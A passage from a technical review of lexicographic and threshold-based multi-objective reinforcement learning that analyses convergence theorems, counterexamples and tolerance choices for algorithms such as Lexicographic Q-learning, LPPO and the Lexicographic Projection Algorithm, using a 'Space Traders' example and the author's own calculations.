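MOSS would choose correctly in both versions of Space Traders if it kept a separate p(B) for each outward route (own arithmetic). It keeps a single p(B), although the probability is 1 after Indirect, 0.9 after Direct and 0.85 after Teleport. With separate values, the agent would learn to return by Direct after an Indirect flight and by Indirect after a Direct flight, and at A it could then compare ID with DI.

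This works because the agent itself chooses the outward route, so each route corresponds to a different policy. Now suppose a robot ends up on one of two roads at random, with equal probability. On each road, driving slowly always succeeds and driving fast succeeds 80% of the time. The user wants an overall success rate of at least 0.9, so the robot can drive fast on one road but not on both. Driving fast saves 2 minutes on the first road and 10 minutes on the second, so the robot should drive fast only on the second.

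The baseline algorithm evaluates each road separately, and 0.8 is too low, so the robot drives slowly on both. A penalty for failure changes nothing, because it adds zero to the robot's running total on either road. MOSS does better if its statistics describe the right policy. But if the robot currently drives fast on the first road, the statistics indicate that speeding up on the second would lower the overall rate to 0.8. Slowing down on the first would be safe but take longer. The robot therefore keeps its present policy, which saves an average of 1 minute per trip, although another would save 5 (own arithmetic).

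In this state, the robot has complete and correct records of how often it takes each road and how well it does there under its current policy. To find the better policy, it would have to evaluate a change on both roads at once, and neither repair includes such a step. The agent with policy options can evaluate such a change, but it is practical only for very small problems.

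## Lexicographic Q-learning with a tolerance, and its convergence theorem

Both repairs kept the user's threshold and were meant to give the agent the information it lacks at planet B. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) instead drop the thresholds and rank the objectives in strict order of priority, so the second objective decides only between policies with exactly the same expected return on the first. They prove that a version of Q-learning converges to an optimal policy for this goal, under conditions that allow random transitions.

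In Space Traders, strict priority selects II rather than DI, because saving time can't make up for the 10% of trips that DI fails to complete. Skalse and colleagues recommend strict priority for users who want a policy to be as safe as possible and don't know in advance how safe it can be. It does not suit a user who would accept a success rate of 0.88 to save time.

### The algorithm

The agent filters actions as in Li and Czarnecki's variant of TLQ, with unclipped values Qᵢ and a tolerance τ instead of a threshold. It applies the filter for each objective in turn, including the last, then picks at random from the remaining actions.

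With a small probability, the agent instead tries any action at random. This probability must fall to zero, but slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring.

Let Aᵢ(s′) be the actions in the next state s′ that pass the filters of all objectives more important than i. After each step, the agent updates its values for every objective:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Qᵢ(s, a) + α · [ rᵢ + γᵢ · max over a′ in Aᵢ(s′) of Qᵢ(s′, a′) ]

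For the first objective, Aᵢ(s′) contains all actions, so the update is ordinary Q-learning. Each objective can have its own discount factor. Skalse and colleagues call this rule Lexicographic Q-learning. It has the same form as the update in the earlier variant, and the new contribution is a proof of convergence.

The tolerance keeps small estimation errors from ruling out equally good actions. If two roads are perfectly safe but the agent currently estimates their safety at 0.998 and 0.996, it would reject the second without a tolerance and never compare their travel times. A tolerance of 0.01 keeps both (own arithmetic). Skalse and colleagues note that the lexicographic algorithm of Gábor and colleagues is the special case with τ = 0. This holds only without Gábor's thresholds, because the newer update doesn't clip values.

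### Why strict priority works with random transitions

Strict priority avoids the failure at B because it leaves the agent no risk to allocate. A policy reaches the highest possible success rate only if it takes a safest action in every state it can reach, because no other state has a safer action left to make up for a riskier one. The agent can therefore tell from the values in a single state which actions are compatible with that rate. With a threshold of 0.88, those values are not enough, because the agent may fly Direct on either leg but not on both (own arithmetic).

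Shakerinava et al. (2025) make a similar distinction in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. They show that optimal policies under lexicographic rewards keep many desirable properties of the single-reward case, while optimal policies in constrained MDPs, where some expected returns must reach fixed levels, lose these properties.

### The five conditions

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues guarantees convergence to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions.

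1. There are finitely many states and actions.
2. The rewards are bounded.
3. Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy reaches a terminal state with probability 1.
4. For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.
5. The tolerance is above zero and below the smallest difference between the values of any two actions in the same state, on any objective.

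The first four conditions are the usual ones for Q-learning with one reward. The fourth implies that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. A learning rate of 1/n on the nth try satisfies the fourth condition, but the constant rate of 0.01 in the Space Traders experiments does not, because the sum of its squares is infinite (own arithmetic). A second theorem gives the same guarantee for a version based on Double Q-learning, which keeps two tables per objective.

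The theorem's conditions do not restrict the transition probabilities or the number of objectives. The guarantee applies only in the limit of infinite learning, so it cannot be used to work out how many episodes the agent needs.

### Two readings of the fifth condition

Skalse and colleagues call the fifth condition "quite strong" because the user generally cannot know the smallest difference in advance. Read literally, the condition also excludes every problem in which two actions have the same value on some objective, because the smallest difference is then zero and no tolerance can be both above zero and below it.

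Taken literally, the condition would exclude most problems of interest. The paper defines a terminal state as one that the agent never leaves and that gives no reward for any action, so all actions there have a value of zero and tie. The condition would therefore rule out every problem with a terminal state and at least two actions, including Space Traders, and the second alternative in condition 3 would never apply (own arithmetic).

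For the remaining problems, the theorem would be true but of little use. Without ties, only one action in each state is best for the first objective, and the tolerance is too small to admit another, so the other objectives would never affect the agent's choice. The agent would learn the same policy as ordinary Q-learning on the first reward.

The paper's supplement repeats the condition without an exception for ties, but the proof does not need to exclude them. The proof handles the objectives one at a time. If the tables for the more important objectives converge, then from some point on the filter with a tolerance keeps exactly the actions that are lexicographically best according to the true values. Learning the next objective is then ordinary Q-learning with fewer actions per state, which converges.

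The claim about the filter also holds when actions tie. The estimates of two tied actions approach the same number, so they eventually differ by less than τ and the filter keeps both actions. If the true values of two actions differ by more than τ, their estimates eventually do too, and the filter removes the worse action. The proof therefore only requires τ to be smaller than the smallest nonzero difference (own arithmetic).

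Skalse and colleagues most likely meant to exempt ties, although they do not state this. Their supplement also discusses how a shrinking tolerance would treat two actions of equal value, so they expect such ties to occur. And without ties there would be little reason to require a positive tolerance, since accurate estimates would single out the best action anyway.

With ties exempt, the theorem guarantees that the agent finds the policies that are best on the first objective, then the best of these on the second, and so on. The second objective still decides only between actions that tie exactly on the first. Such ties are common in some settings, as when a car has several ways to avoid a collision with certainty. In Space Traders, the three routes have different success rates on both legs, so the theorem guarantees that the agent learns II. This would be true even if Indirect took a thousand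 times as long (own arithmetic).

The user also has to choose τ without knowing the smallest non-zero difference. Skalse and colleagues point out that letting τ fall to zero during learning isn't enough to solve this, because if τ falls faster than the estimates of two tied actions approach each other, the agent may go on treating one of them as inferior. They expect a very slow decrease to work but do not prove it. If each estimate is a plain average of n results, the difference between the estimates of two tied actions shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. A tolerance proportional to 1/n would then fall too fast, while one proportional to 1/n^(1/4) would fall slowly enough (own arithmetic).

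### A counterexample for the SARSA versions

Theorem 1 also covers SARSA, which uses the next action actually taken, and Expected SARSA, which averages over the possible next actions. For these two updates, the theorem as stated appears to be false, even if ties are excluded.

Consider a single state with two actions and γ = 0.9.

| Action | First objective | Second objective | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
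| Stay | 1 | 0 | same state again |
| Exit | 5 | 20 | episode ends |

Staying forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 on the first objective, so the agent should always stay. Under this policy, the two actions differ by 5 on the first objective and by 20 on the second. A tolerance of 1 is well below both differences, so it satisfies condition 5.

Suppose the agent currently exits. SARSA values Stay as if the agent will exit at the next step, which gives 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. This is only 0.5 above Exit, so both actions pass the first filter. On the second objective, Exit is worth 20 and Stay is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the agent keeps only Exit. Its estimates are correct for the policy it follows, so further learning does not change them. The agent continues to exit and loses 5 on the first objective (own arithmetic).

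The proof wrongly assumes that the chosen action eventually has the highest current estimate among the acceptable ones. The filter ensures only that its estimate is within τ of the highest. Lexicographic Q-learning avoids this problem because its update for the first objective uses the value of the best next action, so it learns that Stay is worth 10 and rejects Exit.

### What a larger tolerance can cost

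A user might deliberately choose a larger tolerance to give the second objective more influence. Proposition 1 of Skalse and colleagues covers this case. It drops condition 5 and allows any positive tolerance. In the limit, the agent's expected return on the first objective is then at most

τ / (1 − γ)

below that of a lexicographically optimal policy. The same bound holds for the second objective.

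The agent learns Q₁, the values for the first objective, by ordinary Q-learning, so the tolerance does not distort them. Each decision loses at most τ, and the discounted losses add up to at most τ + γτ + γ²τ + … = τ / (1 − γ). Skalse and colleagues show that the agent can lose this much. Their example has one state and two actions, one of which earns τ more at every step, and the agent always takes the other. Li and Czarnecki give the same bound for their variant. The guarantee is weak for long tasks, because with γ = 0.99 a tolerance of 0.01 allows a loss of 1, which is the whole range of a success rate (own arithmetic).

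The tolerance on the first objective also helps with the second. The first filter keeps every action that would pass under strict priority and admits others, so the best value available on the second objective is at least as high as under strict priority. The agent gives up at most τ / (1 − γ) of that best value.

This argument fails at the third objective, because the second filter may remove actions that strict priority would have chosen. Suppose an agent makes a single decision with τ = 1.

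| Action | First objective | Second objective | Third objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| b | 9.5 | 8 | 0 |

Strict priority selects a. With the tolerance, both actions pass the first filter, but the second filter removes a because it falls 3 short on the second objective. The agent takes b and loses 100 on the third objective. It would still take b if the loss were a million, so no bound on this loss in terms of τ is possible (own arithmetic).

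Proposition 1 doesn't guarantee that the policy settles, either. Skalse and colleagues note that the agent might keep switching if an action's value is exactly τ below that of the best action, because small errors can move the action in and out of the acceptable set.

### Tolerances in Space Traders

A user who wants a success rate of at least 0.88 in Space Traders could try setting the tolerance τ to 0.12. This seems the natural choice because the safest policy always succeeds, so a loss of up to 0.12 is acceptable.

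At B, the success values of Indirect, Direct and Teleport are 1, 0.9 and 0.85. They are the same at A, because the update for the first objective assumes that the agent will return by the safest route. The filter therefore accepts the same routes on both legs, and the agent takes the fastest of them each time.

| Tolerance τ | Acceptable routes on each leg | Policy | Chance of success | Minus average time |
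|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | Indirect | II | 1 | −22 |
| 0.1 to just under 0.15 | Indirect, Direct | DD | 0.81 | −12.61 |
| 0.15 to 1 | all three | TT | 0.7225 | 0 |

No single tolerance makes the agent learn DI. With τ = 0.12, it learns DD, which misses the user's requirement and is dominated by TI. With τ at exactly 0.1, a learning agent would keep switching between Direct and Indirect, because Direct is at the boundary of the acceptable set (own arithmetic).

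The loss under DD is larger than the tolerance because each decision uses the tolerance afresh. Flying Direct from A costs 0.1. Flying Direct from B costs another 0.1, but only on the 90% of trips that get there, so the total loss is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. In general, let d(s) be the average number of times that the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted by γ. Let ℓ(s) be how far the chosen action falls below the best true value of Q₁ in s. The total loss on the first objective is then

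Σ over s of d(s) · ℓ(s)

A tolerance limits each ℓ(s), while the user cares about the sum (own arithmetic).

The sum can also be much smaller than the tolerance. In the planning example of Bryce and colleagues, the user wanted the cheapest plan with a success rate of at least 0.6. The best plan continues with π₂ on the branch that occurs 20% of the time. π₁ is safer there by 0.5, but choosing π₂ lowers the overall success rate by only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Any single tolerance from 0.5 to just under 0.75 produces this plan. The tolerance therefore has to be at least 0.5, although the user would accept an overall loss of only 0.2, from 0.8 to 0.6 (own arithmetic).

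Using SARSA instead would make the values at A reflect the risk the agent takes at B, but the agent would still not learn DI. With τ = 0.12, the agent flies Direct from B, so the success values at A become 0.9, 0.81 and 0.765. Direct is within 0.12 of the best and faster than Indirect, so the agent again learns DD (own arithmetic).

In the general form of the algorithm, Skalse and colleagues allow a different tolerance in each state. Setting it to 0.12 at A and to anything below 0.1 at B gives DI, because only Indirect is acceptable at B, while both actions are acceptable at A and Direct is faster. In the version of the game with swapped times, where ID is the intended policy, the two tolerances have to be swapped too. The success rates are the same in both versions, so the user could not choose the right tolerances from the first objective alone. They would have to know on which leg the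 risk saves more time, which is most of what the algorithm was supposed to work out (own arithmetic).

### A slack on the total return

A user could state how much the whole policy may lose instead of setting a tolerance for each decision. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) had built lexicographic value iteration for this purpose in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. It is a planning method, so it computes the values from known transition probabilities rather than learning them from experience.

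For each objective i, the user chooses a slack δᵢ, which is the most that the expected return may fall below the best available value. The algorithm converts the slack into a tolerance for single decisions,

ηᵢ = (1 − γ) · δᵢ

and filters actions as in Lexicographic Q-learning. If every decision gives up at most ηᵢ, the total loss is at most ηᵢ / (1 − γ) = δᵢ.

Wray and colleagues also let the order of the objectives depend on the state. Their main example is a car that can drive itself on certain roads. If the driver is tired, the planner prioritizes using those roads and allows no slack. If the driver is rested, it prioritizes travel time, perhaps with some slack so that the car can drive itself more often.

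Wray and colleagues prove that the loss stays within δᵢ in every state and, unlike in Proposition 1, for every objective. The results differ because they measure loss against different baselines. Skalse and colleagues compare the agent with a policy that follows strict priority, while Wray and colleagues compare it with the best value still available after the more important objectives have removed some actions. In the example with three objectives, only action b is left when the agent comes to the third. The agent gets 0, the best value available, so it loses nothing by Wray and colleagues' measure (own arithmetic).

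Wray and colleagues also prove that the algorithm converges when γ is below 1. If different groups of states have different orders, the proof also assumes that the group with the largest error converges first and then stays fixed. If all states share one order, there is only one group and this assumption is not needed (own inference). They also show that the resulting policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each group of states is a player, so no group can gain by changing only its own part of the policy. A policy that changes several parts together could still be better, and getting from ID to DI in Space Traders requires that kind of change.

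The guarantee on the slack requires tolerances so small that the planner has little flexibility. Space Traders has no discounting (γ = 1), so the formula sets every tolerance to zero. With γ = 0.99, a slack of 0.12 becomes a tolerance of 0.0012. Direct is about 0.1 less safe than Indirect on either leg, so the planner returns II. To make Direct acceptable, the user would have to ask for a slack of about 10 on a success rate that cannot exceed 1. A more generous rule could divide the slack between the trip's two decisions, allowing 0.06 for each, but the planner would still return II (own arithmetic).

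The formula is so strict because it accounts for an agent that gives up the full tolerance at every step forever. Wray and colleagues describe it as a worst-case guarantee and say that users can relax it in practice. Tercan and Prabhu think that slacks that respect the bound are generally too tight to express what users want. They report that *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences* (Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, 2015) makes a similar observation. The algorithm can still be useful when users ignore the bound, but it loses the guarantee. In Space Traders, for example, a tolerance of 0.12 on each decision led to a loss of 0.19.

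Even when an algorithm respects a slack exactly, the slack is not equivalent to a threshold. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, a user with a slack might ask to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest route allows, while a user with a threshold asks to arrive within 30 minutes. In Space Traders, it is easy to convert between the two because the best possible success rate is known to be 1. If pirates made every policy riskier and the best rate fell to 0.8, a slack of 0.12 would permit a rate as low as 0.68. The thresholded ordering with T = 0.88 would choose the policy with a rate of 0.8, because it comes closest to the threshold (own arithmetic).

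### The largest single cost as the first objective

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev et al., 2025) applies lexicographic value iteration to robots that have to reach a goal while their moves sometimes go wrong. The first objective is to keep the largest cost of any single step as low as possible on average. This makes sense if one very narrow passage could stop the robot, however easy the rest of the route is. Less important objectives can be ordinary sums, such as total travel time. The priority order is strict apart from a small tolerance ε, and there are no thresholds.

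A maximum over steps does not add up like a return, so the ordinary Bellman equation fails here as well. Zhang and colleagues solve this by including the largest cost so far in the state. A running total did not help at B in Space Traders, but this method works with random transitions because the criterion takes the largest cost in each episode and then averages over episodes, as ESR does. The robot therefore needs no information about other episodes (own arithmetic).

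The planner can also have a problem like the one in the maze. Once the robot has taken a step that costs 20, it can circle forever through squares that cost no more than 20 and so avoid a higher-cost square on the way to the goal. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by limiting the number of steps and adding a large penalty if the robot doesn't reach the goal. In their first example, the limit is 200 steps and the penalty is a million.

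They argue that value iteration converges for the largest-cost objective alone, because the update preserves the order of value functions and keeps the values within bounds. Contrary to their claim, these two properties do not make the solution unique. In a square where the robot can wait without raising its maximum, many values satisfy the equation. The limit on the number of steps makes the solution unique, because the planner can calculate all values backwards from the last step (own arithmetic).

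The paper gives no theorem for the full algorithm with several ranked objectives, and no bound on the effect of ε. Such a bound would have to allow for a loss of ε at each step, so with 200 steps and ε = 0.1 the expected largest cost could rise by up to 20 (own arithmetic). The evidence for the algorithm is two examples on a small grid, with one trajectory shown for each. In both, the robot passed through a gateway with a cost of 30 instead of one with a cost of 90.

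## Policy-gradient methods for ranked objectives

A tolerance limits what the agent gives up in each state, while the user cares about what it gives up over a whole episode. Policy-gradient methods work with whole episodes throughout. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network, which set the probability of each action in each state. Each objective i then has a single number to improve:

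Jᵢ(θ) = expected return on objective i from the starting state, under the policy with parameters θ

Under SER, the user's threshold applies to the policy's average return, so the agent can check it once for the whole policy. Tercan and Prabhu consider policy-gradient methods better suited to thresholds than TLQ, partly because these methods don't need a different threshold in each state.

### Changing several decisions together

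The gradient ∇Jᵢ is the direction in which a small change to θ raises Jᵢ fastest. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, estimates it by averaging the following sum over complete episodes:

Σ over t of Gₜ · ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards. A step in this direction favours actions that led to high returns.

In Space Traders without the Teleport action, let x and y be the probabilities that the agent flies Direct from A and from B. The agent completes the trip with probability (1 − 0.1x)(1 − 0.1y), so raising y lowers this probability by 0.1 · (1 − 0.1x) times the increase (own arithmetic). The factor 1 − 0.1x is the probability of reaching B, which plain TLQ ignores and MOSS has to count separately. A policy gradient includes it automatically because trips that end before B contribute nothing to the gradient estimate for B.

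The agent can also get from ID to DI. Changing only one of the two decisions doesn't help, which is why MOSS could stay at ID. A gradient step can change both probabilities slightly, and along at least one path to DI the trip keeps getting faster while its success rate never falls below 0.9 (own arithmetic).

| Direct from A | Direct from B | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ID) | 100% | 0.9 | 19.9 |
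| 50% | 50% | 0.9025 | 17.25 |
| 100% (DI) | 0% | 0.9 | 14.5 |

The same is true of the robot that drives fast on the wrong road. It can gradually shift the risk from the first road to the second, keeping its overall success rate at 0.9 while the average time saved rises from 1 minute to 5 (my calculation).

The intermediate policies on such a path are randomised, and the final policy may be too, since some randomised policies beat DI. But a user who wants fixed actions can't just keep the most likely action in each state. For example, suppose the agent leaves A by Teleport on 80% of trips and by Indirect on the rest, and always returns by Indirect. It completes 88% of its trips, but always taking the more likely route from A gives TI, which completes 85% (own arithmetic).

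Policy gradients have their own weakness when the agent sets x with the usual logistic function of a parameter. The gradient for that parameter is proportional to x(1 − x), which is about 250 times smaller at x = 0.001 than at x = 0.5 (own arithmetic). An agent that settles on ID early may therefore take very long to leave it.

With several objectives there are several gradients, and they often conflict. The three algorithms below differ mainly in how they combine them.

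### A Lagrangian method for strict priority

Besides Lexicographic Q-learning, Skalse and colleagues developed a policy-gradient algorithm for strict priority. After optimising the objectives that rank above i, the agent solves this problem:

maximise Jᵢ(θ) subject to Jⱼ(θ) ≥ kⱼ − τ for every j < i

The number kⱼ is the level the agent has reached on objective j. The tolerance τ applies to the expected return of the whole policy, whereas the tolerance in Lexicographic Q-learning applies to each decision separately. τ is included for a technical reason, because the method needs at least one policy that satisfies the constraints with room to spare. It shrinks to zero during learning.

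Each constraint has a multiplier λⱼ, which works as an adjustable weight. The agent repeats two updates:

θ ← θ + β · ( ∇Jᵢ(θ) + Σ over j < i of λⱼ · ∇Jⱼ(θ) )

λⱼ ← max( 0, λⱼ + η · ( kⱼ − τ − Jⱼ(θ) ) )

When the return on objective j falls too low, λⱼ grows and the next policy updates give that objective more weight. At each update, the agent improves a weighted sum of the objectives, using weights it finds itself. In Space Traders, a large enough multiplier produces II, the strict-priority policy, but no multiplier makes DI the best policy, just as no penalty for failed trips does.

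Skalse and colleagues expect optimising the objectives one after another to be slow, so their algorithm learns them all at once, at different speeds. The critics, which are learned value estimates that make the gradients less noisy, update fastest. Next come the policy updates for the first objective, then the multipliers, then the policy updates for the second objective, and so on. The ratio of each learning rate to the next faster one tends to zero, so each process eventually behaves as if the faster ones had converged and the slower ones were fixed.

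With many objectives, these learning rates are hard to keep far apart. Each rate must meet the same conditions as in Q-learning, so if the rates are powers of the step number t, their exponents must be at least −1 and below −1/2. Ten objectives need 21 different exponents in this range. Even if the exponents are evenly spaced, neighbouring rates differ by a factor of only about 1.4 after a million steps (own arithmetic).

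### Theorem 3 and its corollaries

Theorem 3 of Skalse and colleagues extends convergence guarantees from one objective to several. If the single-objective algorithm converges to a local optimum, within some error ε, the lexicographic version converges to a local lexicographic optimum. If the single-objective algorithm converges to a global optimum, so does the lexicographic version. The size of ε depends on how well the policy and the critics can represent the true solution. The theorem allows random transitions, but it requires bounded rewards, a policy that is smooth in its parameters, the same form of objective function for every objective, and critics that converge when the policy stays fixed.

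Two corollaries apply this to specific algorithms.

- Lexicographic A2C (LA2C) builds on a standard actor-critic method, which trains a policy and critics together. It converges to a local lexicographic optimum, within ε. The problem must have finitely many states and actions, the critics must be linear in independent features, and the agent must be able to get from every state to every other under every policy.
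- Lexicographic PPO (LPPO) builds on Proximal Policy Optimisation, which discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. It converges to a global lexicographic optimum, within ε, if the policy and critics are two-layer neural networks and the critics can represent the true values of every policy. If the penalty on large changes is also strong enough, ε tends to zero as the networks become infinitely wide.

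The proof of Theorem 3 contains a doubtful step. It uses global convergence on one objective to conclude that each objective is invex, meaning that every point with a zero gradient is a global optimum. It then treats a weighted sum of these objectives as invex too, but a sum of invex functions is not invex in general. For example, exp(−(x + 2)²) and 2·exp(−(x − 2)²) each have a zero gradient only at their peak. Their sum has two peaks, one about twice as high as the other, and an agent climbing the lower one would stop there (own arithmetic).

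In reinforcement learning, if all objectives share one discount factor, a weighted sum of expected returns is the expected return for the weighted sum of the rewards. An algorithm that reaches the global optimum for every possible reward therefore also reaches it for this sum, as long as the multipliers used as weights stay fixed. The theorem as stated allows different discount factors, which this argument doesn't cover (own arithmetic).

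None of these results applies to a threshold set by the user. Tercan and Prabhu point out that the method never treats two values above a threshold as equal.

### Tests against constrained algorithms

Skalse and colleagues first measured how learning time grows with the number of rewards. They generated 30 random problems for each setting, with 256 or 512 states and four actions. The number of episodes until an agent's average reward settled grew more slowly than the number of rewards. The measurement doesn't show whether the agents learned the right policies.

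The main experiments had two objectives, low cost and high reward. LA2C, LPPO and a deep version of Lexicographic Q-learning called LDQN minimised cost first and maximised reward second. Their competitors had fixed limits instead:

- RCPO limits the expected cost.
- AproPO keeps the average reward and the average cost within set ranges.
- VaR_AC limits the probability that the cost exceeds a set level.

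Each algorithm had ten runs in each environment.

In CartSafe, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. All the algorithms except VaR_AC learned fairly safe policies. Among these, LDQN earned the most reward, about as much as ordinary algorithms that ignore the cost. RCPO and AproPO came next, followed by LA2C and LPPO, which reduced the cost more aggressively. In a separate test, increasing LDQN's tolerance from 0 to 1 changed its performance only gradually.

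GridNav is the most relevant test here because its transitions are random. The agent crosses a large grid to a goal, and at each step it moves in a random direction with probability 0.1. Entering an unsafe square incurs a cost. LDQN was the safest algorithm but earned no reward. LA2C, LPPO, RCPO and VaR_AC were about equally safe. Of these four, LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward, while RCPO earned little. AproPO did badly on both objectives.

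LDQN's result may be correct under strict priority, even though it looks like a failure. If every route to the goal passes near unsafe squares, random moves make every route slightly risky, and the safest policy is to stay away from the goal. LDQN would then rank first under the user's ordering, although a user willing to accept a small risk would prefer LA2C or LPPO (own inference).

In Intersection, a car has to cross dense traffic, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a cost of 1 for each collision. All the algorithms collided about as often as a random agent, but they still learned to reach the destination more often. LA2C and RCPO earned the most reward among the algorithms that took the cost into account. Skalse and colleagues regard the failure to reduce collisions as graceful, since the agent still improves the second objective. That improvement may matter little to a user who puts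 safety first.

The networks in these experiments were far from meeting the conditions of the second corollary. They had no hidden layer in GridNav and two hidden layers of 24 neurons in CartSafe. GridNav had random transitions, but only the competing algorithms were given fixed limits. LA2C and LPPO have not been tested there with a threshold. Both may learn randomised policies.

### Projecting one gradient onto cones around others

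The Lexicographic Projection Algorithm (LPA) of Tercan and Prabhu uses the user's thresholds. At each step, the agent finds the most important objective still below its threshold, or takes the last objective if all the others have reached theirs. It computes the gradient for this objective and adjusts it so that the step does not harm the more important objectives.

An earlier method by Uchibe and Doya allowed any direction at an angle of at most 90° to the gradient of each protected objective. At exactly 90°, the protected objective does not change to a first approximation, but if it curves downwards, any step of nonzero length lowers it. LPA therefore limits the angle to at most 90° − Δ. For each protected gradient a, the allowed directions form a cone around a.

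If g is already inside the cone, it stays as it is. Otherwise, let φ be the angle between a and g. Projection turns g towards a until the angle is 90° − Δ, and the new length is

‖g‖ · sin(φ + Δ)

By my own calculation, this is equivalent to the longer formula in the paper as long as φ + Δ is below 180°. A larger Δ protects the more important objective better but slows progress on the current one.

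Tercan and Prabhu illustrate the algorithm with two functions of two variables:

F₁(x, y) = −4x² − y² + xy

F₂(x, y) = −(x − 1)² − (y − 0.5)²

The threshold on F₁ is −0.5 and Δ is 2°. F₂ is highest at (1, 0.5), but F₁ is −3.75 there, so the agent has to stop before reaching that point. In the reported run, the agent ignored F₂ until F₁ reached its threshold, then improved F₂ while keeping F₁ above the threshold.

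The table shows what the cone adds in a single step from (0.35, 0), where F₁ is −0.49, just above its threshold. At that point the gradient of F₁ is (−2.8, 0.35) and the gradient of F₂ is (1.3, 1), so the angle between them is about 135°. The step is 0.05 times the projected gradient (figures calculated for this report).

| Largest allowed angle | Direction | F₁ after the step | F₂ after the step |
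|---|---|---|---|
| before the step | – | −0.490 | −0.673 |
| 90° | (0.143, 1.145) | −0.493 | −0.609 |
| 88° | (0.099, 1.108) | −0.487 | −0.614 |

A step at 90° lowers F₁ slightly, and repeated steps would take it below the threshold. A step at 88° raises F₁ and still improves F₂ almost as much as a step at 90°.

Because of this caution, F₁ tends to keep rising after it has met its threshold, although the user no longer values the increase. Tercan and Prabhu therefore add an optional rule under which the agent protects a satisfied objective only if its value is close to the threshold. The agent can then give up some of the surplus to improve the next objective.

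LPA can also depart from the user's ordering when a threshold is unreachable. Suppose no policy reaches T on the first objective and several tie for the closest. TLO would choose among those by the second objective, but LPA keeps optimizing the first and never moves on to the second (own arithmetic).

### The concavity assumption

Proposition 5.1 of Tercan and Prabhu guarantees that each step improves the current objective without lowering any more important one, unless the agent has reached an optimum or a point where no direction lies inside all the cones. The proposition assumes that the steps are small enough and that the objectives are smooth and concave, which means that none of them has separate peaks.

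Expected return is not generally concave in the policy's action probabilities. In Space Traders, the success rate is 1 under II and 0.81 under DD, an average of 0.905. The policy halfway between them flies Direct half the time on each leg. Its success rate is below that average, at 0.95² = 0.9025, because the success rates of the two legs multiply (own arithmetic).

If a neural network's parameters can take any value, a concave objective must either be constant or fall without limit in some direction. Expected return can't fall without limit if rewards are bounded and either discounted or collected over episodes with a maximum length. Under these conditions, the concavity assumption fails for every objective that the policy can influence (my own derivation).

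Much of the guarantee survives without concavity. If the gradient of J changes at a rate of at most L, a step of size α in direction u satisfies

J(θ + αu) ≥ J(θ) + α · ∇J(θ)·u − ½ · L · α² · ‖u‖²

Inside the cone, ∇J(θ)·u is at least ‖∇J(θ)‖ · ‖u‖ · sin Δ. A step therefore cannot lower J as long as

α ≤ 2 · ‖∇J(θ)‖ · sin Δ / (L · ‖u‖)

Without concavity, the agent can still protect the more important objectives at every step, but it has no guarantee about where it stops. It may reach a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would be better (own arithmetic).

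### Comparing one episode with the threshold

The proposition also assumes that the agent knows the true values and gradients. In the learning version, Lexicographic REINFORCE, the agent has to estimate them. The pseudocode runs one episode, adds up the rewards for each objective, and compares these totals, not averages over many episodes, with the thresholds before updating the policy.

This makes little difference in a deterministic environment once the policy has nearly settled, because almost all episodes are then the same. In Space Traders, though, a single trip has a success value of 1 or 0, and neither is close to the policy's success rate. After a failed trip, the agent tries to improve the success objective because 0 is below the threshold of 0.88. But every Gₜ for that objective is 0, so the gradient estimate is zero and the policy doesn't change. After a successful trip, the agent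 considers the threshold met and optimizes time instead.

With the optional rule switched on, the test doesn't even protect success, because 1 is well above 0.88. An agent with separate action probabilities for each state would then drift towards TT, the fastest policy, which completes only 72% of its trips. Averaging many episodes before each comparison would make the test match the user's criterion again (own arithmetic).

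### Mazes and a fruit tree

Tercan and Prabhu tested Lexicographic REINFORCE on three deterministic tasks, using a two-layer network as the policy. They counted a run on either maze as successful if the final policy succeeded in 90 of 100 episodes.

In the first maze, the more important objective was to avoid bad tiles and reach the goal, and the second was to arrive quickly. The first objective gave penalties of 4 and 5 on bad tiles and a reward of 1 at the goal. TLQ is known to fail when the constrained objective gives rewards along the way. Lexicographic REINFORCE succeeded with 7 of 10 random seeds.

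The second maze reversed the priorities, so that reaching the goal was the first objective and avoiding bad tiles the second, as in the maze where TLQ walks into the wall. A policy that keeps walking into the wall never reaches the goal, so its return on the first objective is 0 and the agent goes back to improving that objective. After 4,000 learning episodes, 4 of 10 seeds had produced a successful policy. The method can therefore solve a problem that TLQ fails to solve, but not reliably.

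In the third task, Fruit Tree Navigation, the agent starts at the root of a binary tree and chooses left or right five times to reach one of 32 fruits. Each fruit contains different amounts of six nutrients, which are the task's objectives, and only one fruit suits the user. With a well-chosen Δ, the agent learned to reach that fruit. The version that allowed angles of up to 90° failed, as did TLQ. The results are averages over only three seeds and depend strongly on Δ. Tercan and Prabhu expect a less noisy algorithm, such as an actor-critic method, to reduce this dependence.

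LPA therefore combines thresholds with policies that may be randomised, but its designers did not test it with random transitions.

### LPPG-RL

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, return to strict priority, because they consider thresholds too hard to set without prior knowledge. They also return to the 90° limit, but they compute the direction differently. If gᵢ is the gradient for objective i and M is the least important objective, the agent looks for the direction d that solves

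minimise ‖d − g_M‖² subject to gᵢ·d ≥ 0 for every i

This is the direction closest to the last objective's gradient that doesn't lower any objective to a first approximation.

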